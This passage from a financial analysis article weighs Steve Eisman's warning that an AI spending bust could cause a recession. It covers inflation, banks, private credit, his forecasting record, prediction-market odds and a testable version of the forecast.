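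The experience of 2001 is encouraging, however. Inflation was also about 3.7% when the Fed began cutting rates in January of that year. It lowered its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within 12 months, and inflation fell to 1.6%. An AI bust would probably reduce inflation too, since data centres would compete less for chips, electricity and electricians. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reports that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, expects AI to raise the economy's capacity in the long run without necessarily raising inflation, but that would do little to lower inflation in a year when oil is expensive.

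Oil is the more serious obstacle. War in the Middle East has kept the price above $100 a barrel, according to Lawder. Xinhua reports that the IMF assumes in its forecast that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will broadly return to prewar levels only by October 2027. If the strait stayed closed during an AI bust, the Fed would have to choose between supporting jobs and controlling prices. A weaker dollar, which the IMF includes in its scenario, would make that choice harder by raising import prices, though it would also help American exporters.

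Mortgage rates might not fall as they usually do in a crash, when investors buy government bonds and push yields down. Kurtenbach reports that Athanasios Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official, listed rising bond yields as a risk alongside an AI correction. If yields kept rising while shares fell, families would face more expensive mortgages as their savings shrank.

### Savings, banks and private credit

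American households save less than 4% of their income after tax, which leaves a lot of room for spending to fall. If households raised their saving rate by one percentage point, they would spend roughly $240 billion less a year, or 0.7% of GDP. That is a little more than the loss in the 10% correction above, and saving would still be low by past standards. In GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*, Marieke Blom, the chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, named AI's effects on investment and share wealth among the large uncertainties facing the US.

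Banks are much stronger than they were before the last financial crisis. Large American banks hold more than twice as much capital, relative to the risks they take, as they did in early 2009. The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test assumed that share prices halved and unemployment rose to 10%, and all 22 banks tested stayed above their minimum capital requirements. Such a test can miss a new danger, but it assumed a much larger fall in share prices than the 28% in Perkins's scenario.

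Eisman thinks the danger has moved from the banks to private credit, where outsiders can see much less of what lenders own. Webull reports that he worries most about loans to software companies. Their customers are moving money from software subscriptions to AI hardware, which makes it harder for the companies to repay. A fall in AI spending could help those companies but ruin others that borrowed to build data centres. A private credit fund with both kinds of loans would be partly protected, unlike one that had lent only to data centres.

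### Government support

Michael Burry expects the government to "pull out all the stops" to save the AI boom and the stock market, but thinks the problem is "too big to save", according to 1001rss' *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry sounds alarm on AI bubble*. He is probably wrong about the debt, because Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system in 2008, several times the losses implied by Eisman's estimates for AI loans and bonds. The government could guarantee some of that debt, buy computing power for its own use, or lend to a data centre operator until new tenants moved in.

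Politics could prevent or delay such a rescue. Democrats will control Congress from January, and many voters would object to giving public money to AI companies that some state governments are trying to keep out. Deficits and public debt are already high, so heavy new borrowing might push up bond yields. Help for households, such as tax rebates or longer unemployment benefits, would be easier to defend and would support spending more directly. Some of this help happens without a vote, because people who lose income pay less tax and those who lose their jobs can claim benefits.

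Burry's case is stronger on share prices. No government could replace $20 trillion of lost share value, and a rescue that kept OpenAI's data centres open would not produce the growth investors had paid for.

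## How much weight the forecast deserves

Eisman has worried about AI shares since at least September 2025, but his reasons have changed. At first he compared the boom with the internet bubble. By June 2026 he had turned against the hyperscalers, and since August he has focused on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fourteen months of warnings

In September 2025 he recalled that the analysts of 1999 had expected the internet to conquer the world, and said they were right. Daily Hodl's *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Issues Warning on Large Tech Firm Overspending* (2025) reports his concern that the market could still collapse as it did in the early 2000s if AI did not start to produce results. The S&P 500 was then at about 6,510. Even at its low on 20 November 2026 it was more than 6% higher, so an investor who sold because of the comparison has lost by it so far. (Eisman doesn't seem to have told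 anyone to sell.)

A month later Eisman said the US economy was barely growing outside AI. *'Big Short' investor Steve Eisman warns* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives his arithmetic. He took growth of 1.8%, worth about $530 billion, and subtracted the $400 billion that the largest technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure. But only the increase in spending adds to growth. Those companies had already spent roughly $240 billion in 2024, so he should have subtracted about $160 billion, which leaves growth of 1.3% outside AI. Allowing for imported chips would raise that figure.

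In February, *Now Top Investors Are Doubting the AI Revolution* (Celarier, 2026) listed Eisman among the doubters, along with Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree. But Eisman still liked part of the AI business. In June he told Tully that he preferred Nvidia and two makers of networking equipment, Arista and Cisco, to the hyperscalers that buy from them. He argued that AI has no "moats", or lasting advantages that keep customers from leaving. In his view, users can switch between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the sellers have to cut prices, whereas chips and networking gear are customised and harder to replace.

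By mid-August, Eisman's main concern was the boom's dependence on two labs, the subject of *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Warns* (Scott, 2026). At the end of that month he was already linking OpenAI's failure to an "immediate recession", a phrase in the headline of *Market Bubble Trigger* (Mark, 2026). On 9 November Lange quoted him as "starting to think" the same thing, although he had first said it ten weeks earlier.

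Eisman made a different argument in his podcast of 20 November, recorded while Jensen Huang was out of his job at Nvidia. He said Huang had created "a virtual vertical holding company" by investing in or lending to labs and neoclouds that bought Nvidia's chips. Without that support, he argued, investors would have to judge each company on its own merits, and AI was "no longer one trade". *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"* (Lange, 2026) found some support for this in share prices, since AMD had gained 115% in 2026 and Oracle had lost 41%.

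Three days later Huang returned and AI shares jumped together. By 27 November Eisman was again grouping AI companies into one large block. The two views are compatible, because shares can perform very differently over a year and still fall on the same bad day, but they lead to different advice. An investor who expects AI shares to perform differently can protect a portfolio by choosing them carefully, while one who expects them to fall together has to own fewer of them.

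### What he got right and wrong

Eisman's most specific forecast about AI was partly right. In June he expected Meta and Microsoft to follow Alphabet in selling new shares, according to Benzinga. In October Meta announced a $95 billion share sale, but Microsoft borrowed $25 billion instead. His reasoning also held up, because free cash flow turned negative at three of the four largest spenders.

He was early in calling OpenAI the "weak sister" of the two labs. The report that its revenue had stopped growing came out three months later, on 4 December. Neither lab has failed, so his larger claims about a recession remain untested.

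His preference for suppliers looks worse. Nvidia's market value fell from almost $6 trillion on 6 October to about $3 trillion on 20 November, and in the last week of that decline Nvidia lost three times as much as Microsoft. Part of the loss came from Huang's departure and questions about Nvidia's accounting, which Eisman could hardly have predicted in June. But his argument was already weak, because if the hyperscalers are running short of cash, the companies that depend on their orders are in danger too.

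### The odds he gave on 9 November

Eisman saw a 30% chance of a bear case in which the economy falls into recession and share prices crash, Lange reports. It would also unwind much of the private credit and private equity that has gone into AI. He gave the bull case 30% as well. The remaining 40% presumably belongs to a middle case, such as a slower buildout without a recession. (These percentages are probabilities and have nothing to do with the 30% cut in spending.)

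On these numbers, Eisman thought there was a 70% chance of avoiding the crash, and that a boom was as likely as a bust. The headline on Puri's article mentions only the bad outcome, and its "could" fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 95%.

Suppose the index returns −35% in Eisman's bear case, 5% in his middle case and 20% in his bull case. (He gave no such returns.) Weighted by his odds, the average return is −2.5%. When government bonds yield about 5%, that is a reason to own fewer shares. But the average loss is much smaller than the 35% that someone deciding whether to sell might prepare for after reading the headline.

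The 10% to 30% slowdown that Eisman welcomed on 2 December probably belongs in his bull or middle case. He gave no time frame for his odds, and a 30% chance of a crash within a year is a much more pessimistic forecast than a 30% chance within ten years.

### His record outside subprime mortgages

Eisman had covered subprime lenders as a stock analyst in the 1990s, so he knew the business well when he bet against it. In his next famous call, in 2010, he made a similar argument about for-profit colleges in the United States, saying they were making money from federal student loans that many students would never be able to repay. Two of the largest chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Educational Services, collapsed in 2015 and 2016.

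His results as a general investor were less impressive. After leaving FrontPoint he started a hedge fund, Emrys Partners, which returned about 11% in 2013, when the S&P 500 returned 32% including dividends. He closed it the following year. The comparison is a little unfair because hedge funds often hold positions that lose money in a rising market, but investors who pay a hedge fund's high fees expect better results.

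Eisman's bet against Tesla is the closest parallel to his warning about AI. He disclosed the bet in 2018 and had given up by February 2020, saying that some shares become so detached from valuation that an investor has to walk away. Tesla's share price had more than doubled over that period. The experience may explain his caution in June, when he told Tully that SpaceX's valuation was ridiculous but would not advise anyone to short it, since "a lot of things can be ridiculous for a long time".

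These are only the calls that people remember, and nobody seems to have scored all his forecasts. These calls suggest that he is good at spotting borrowers who cannot repay and less good at timing popular technology shares. That is a reason to take his concerns about Oracle, the neoclouds and private credit more seriously than his views on the whole index.

### Why one success proves little

Suppose 1,000 investors each bet on a crash. Ten of them have real skill and a 50% chance of being right, while the other 990 have a 2% chance. About 25 will be right, 20 of them by luck. Being right raises the chance that an investor is skilled from 1% to about 20%, which is useful evidence, but luck is still the more likely explanation. Eisman deserves more credit than a random member of the 25, because he was also right about why the mortgages would fail.

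Correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using forecasts that economists gave The Wall Street Journal between 2002 and 2005. They counted a result as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record overall. People who often predict extremes catch more of the rare events, but they are also wrong more often in ordinary periods.

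Stock market forecasters as a group do about as well as a coin toss. *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters* (2018), by David Bailey and colleagues, graded 6,627 forecasts by 68 well-known forecasters, most of them made between 2005 and 2012. About 48% were right. US shares rise in most years, so someone who always predicted a gain would probably have done better. A few of the 68 scored well above average, but in a group that size, some would do so by chance.

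*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School studied warnings in the press. They used a language model to sort 796,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist. About 468,000 had substantial discussion of financial markets, and the model scored these for signs of speculation. Three statistical models then used the scores to estimate the probability of a bubble, which was 97% for September 2026 and 94% before the dot-com crash.

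The study supports Eisman's general suspicion of the boom. However, a language model trained on text about how the 1990s ended may be better at recognising that decade's warnings than a reader at the time was. The economists also found that the press constantly "cries wolf". Warnings are most newsworthy when investors are already frightened, and the press picked up Eisman's just after the S&P 500 had fallen for seven days in a row. That was its longest losing streak since 2020, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

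A 97% chance that a bubble exists is also no guide to when it will burst. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the S&P 500 was at 744. The index doubled over the next three years or so, and even at its low of 777 in October 2002 it was higher than when he spoke.

### Bears, bystanders and bulls

Michael Burry is more pessimistic than Eisman and has bet money on his view. His best argument is that companies are building more than customers will use. Fortune (2025) reports that in a November 2025 essay subtitled "Supply-Side Gluttony", he compared Nvidia with Cisco in the late 1990s. Cisco's shares collapsed even though the internet succeeded, so his argument holds even if AI is as useful as its supporters expect.

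The size of Burry's bets is easy to misread. In autumn 2025 a regulatory filing showed that his firm held options on $912 million of shares in Palantir, a data software company. Burry said the options had cost $9.2 million, which was the most he could lose. Such a bet can pay many times its cost, so it can make sense even if he thinks a fall in the share price is unlikely.

Many other sceptics have not bet against AI. The Information reported in a headline that Wall Street's big bears were not yet ready to do so. The finance professor Itay Goldstein gives the main reason in Penn Today: "identifying a bubble is one thing; predicting when it will pop is another". An investor who borrows a share and sells it for $100 gains $50 if the price drops to $50. If the price reaches $200 first, the investor is down $100 and may have to buy the share back before it falls.

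Eisman looks like one of these bystanders, but he no longer runs a fund, and private investors do not have to publish their holdings.

Bulls such as Morgan Stanley and the market strategist Ed Yardeni expect the hyperscalers to keep spending. Their best evidence is the shortage of computing capacity, since demand would have to weaken a lot before the cloud companies had idle machines.

*Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes optimists who see only a delay in the boom and a chance to buy shares at a discount, and pessimists who think AI spending could stop suddenly with nothing ready to replace it. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments make a sudden stop in spending unlikely, but new financing could stop that quickly because lenders can refuse it overnight.

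### What prediction markets say

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 6 cents implies a probability of about 6%. The published figures from 2026 cover different events and periods.

| Source | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, in Webull | July | AI bubble bursts | end of 2026 | 17% |
| Polymarket, in Webull | July | US recession | end of 2026 | about 12% |
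| Kalshi | end of August | US recession | end of 2027 | about 30% |
| Polymarket | 10 October | AI bubble bursts | end of 2026 | 6% |
| Eisman | 9 November | recession and market crash | none | 30% |

The 17% figure is out of date. By October it had fallen to 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That figure is also out of date, because it comes from four days after the index's record and before the November sell-off.

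Traders' 6% was closer to Eisman's 30% than it looks, because it covered only the 82 days left in the year on 10 October. If the risk had stayed the same for a full year, the figure would have been about 24%. By the same method, July's 17% becomes roughly a third, so part of the drop from 17% to 6% reflects the shorter time left.

Polymarket's definition of a burst is unusual. According to a copy of the rules in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, at least three of these six events must happen within 90 days:

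- Nvidia closes 50% below its record.
- A leading fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1 or less (the rules do not give the unit, but it is presumably an hour) for five days in a row.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its record.

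Nvidia came very close to meeting the first condition on 20 November and may have met it. The last condition can be met without an AI bust. Super Micro, a server maker, lost more than half its value between March and November 2024, partly because of accounting problems. Capex and the S&P 500 are not part of the rules, so the index could have a severe correction without a "burst", and the contract could pay out without a cut in spending.

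The market is also small. Accrue shows about $14,000 available for trading, so one determined trader could move the price. And sellers have little reason to push an unlikely event from 6% down to 2%, since they would tie up their money to earn a few cents.

The recession figures are harder to reconcile with Eisman's odds. A recession with a crash cannot be more likely than a recession from any cause. If Kalshi's 30% chance of a recession was right and Eisman's forecast has the same deadline, his odds would require nearly every possible recession to come with a market crash. JPMorgan's economists were slightly more pessimistic than Kalshi's traders in the middle of the year, putting the chance of a recession at 35%.

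### A version that can be tested

A fair test needs a fixed list of companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the best choice because they publish capex every quarter on the same schedule. Adding Oracle would complicate the dates, and adding neoclouds would count some chips twice. As in the earlier calculations, the baselines are $730 billion for 2026 and a planned $1 trillion for 2027. It is better to set the 2027 figure now, because a company that lowers its target can later claim to have met it.

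| Forecast | Capex of the four companies in 2027 | What else must happen by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisman's slowdown | $700–900 billion | nothing |
| The headline | $511 billion or less | the S&P 500 falls at least 10% |
| Eisman's bear case | any amount | the S&P 500 falls at least 20% and a recession begins |

Any fall in the index should be measured from its highest close on or after 2 December 2026, so that the autumn correction does not count. If the index never closes above its 2 December level of 7,401, a 10% fall would take it to 6,661 and a 20% fall to 5,921. The fall may come before the cut in spending, as it did at Cisco.

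The 10% fall alone would be weak evidence of any forecaster's skill. The figures Veiga cites include 39 falls of at least 10% since 1946, about one every two years. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one is about 39% in any year and 62% in any two years. A commentator who predicts a correction every year will therefore be right fairly often without knowing anything about AI.

The headline can't be tested unless spending falls by 30%, because it only describes what could follow such a fall. Eisman's forecast of a slowdown is easier to judge. He will have been too pessimistic if capex exceeds $900 billion, and will have underestimated the cut if it comes in below $700 billion. The companies will probably publish the full-year figures by early February 2028.

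Eisman's 30% bear case should be scored rather than judged right or wrong, because a 30% event usually doesn't happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Eisman would score 0.49 if the crash came and 0.09 if it didn't. A forecaster who had said 6% would score 0.88 if it came and less than 0.01 if it didn't. It would take dozens of such forecasts to show which of them had better judgment.

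The recession part of the forecast will take longest to check. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates US recessions, did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. The first useful evidence on spending should come in late January and early February 2027, when the four companies report results and update their plans.
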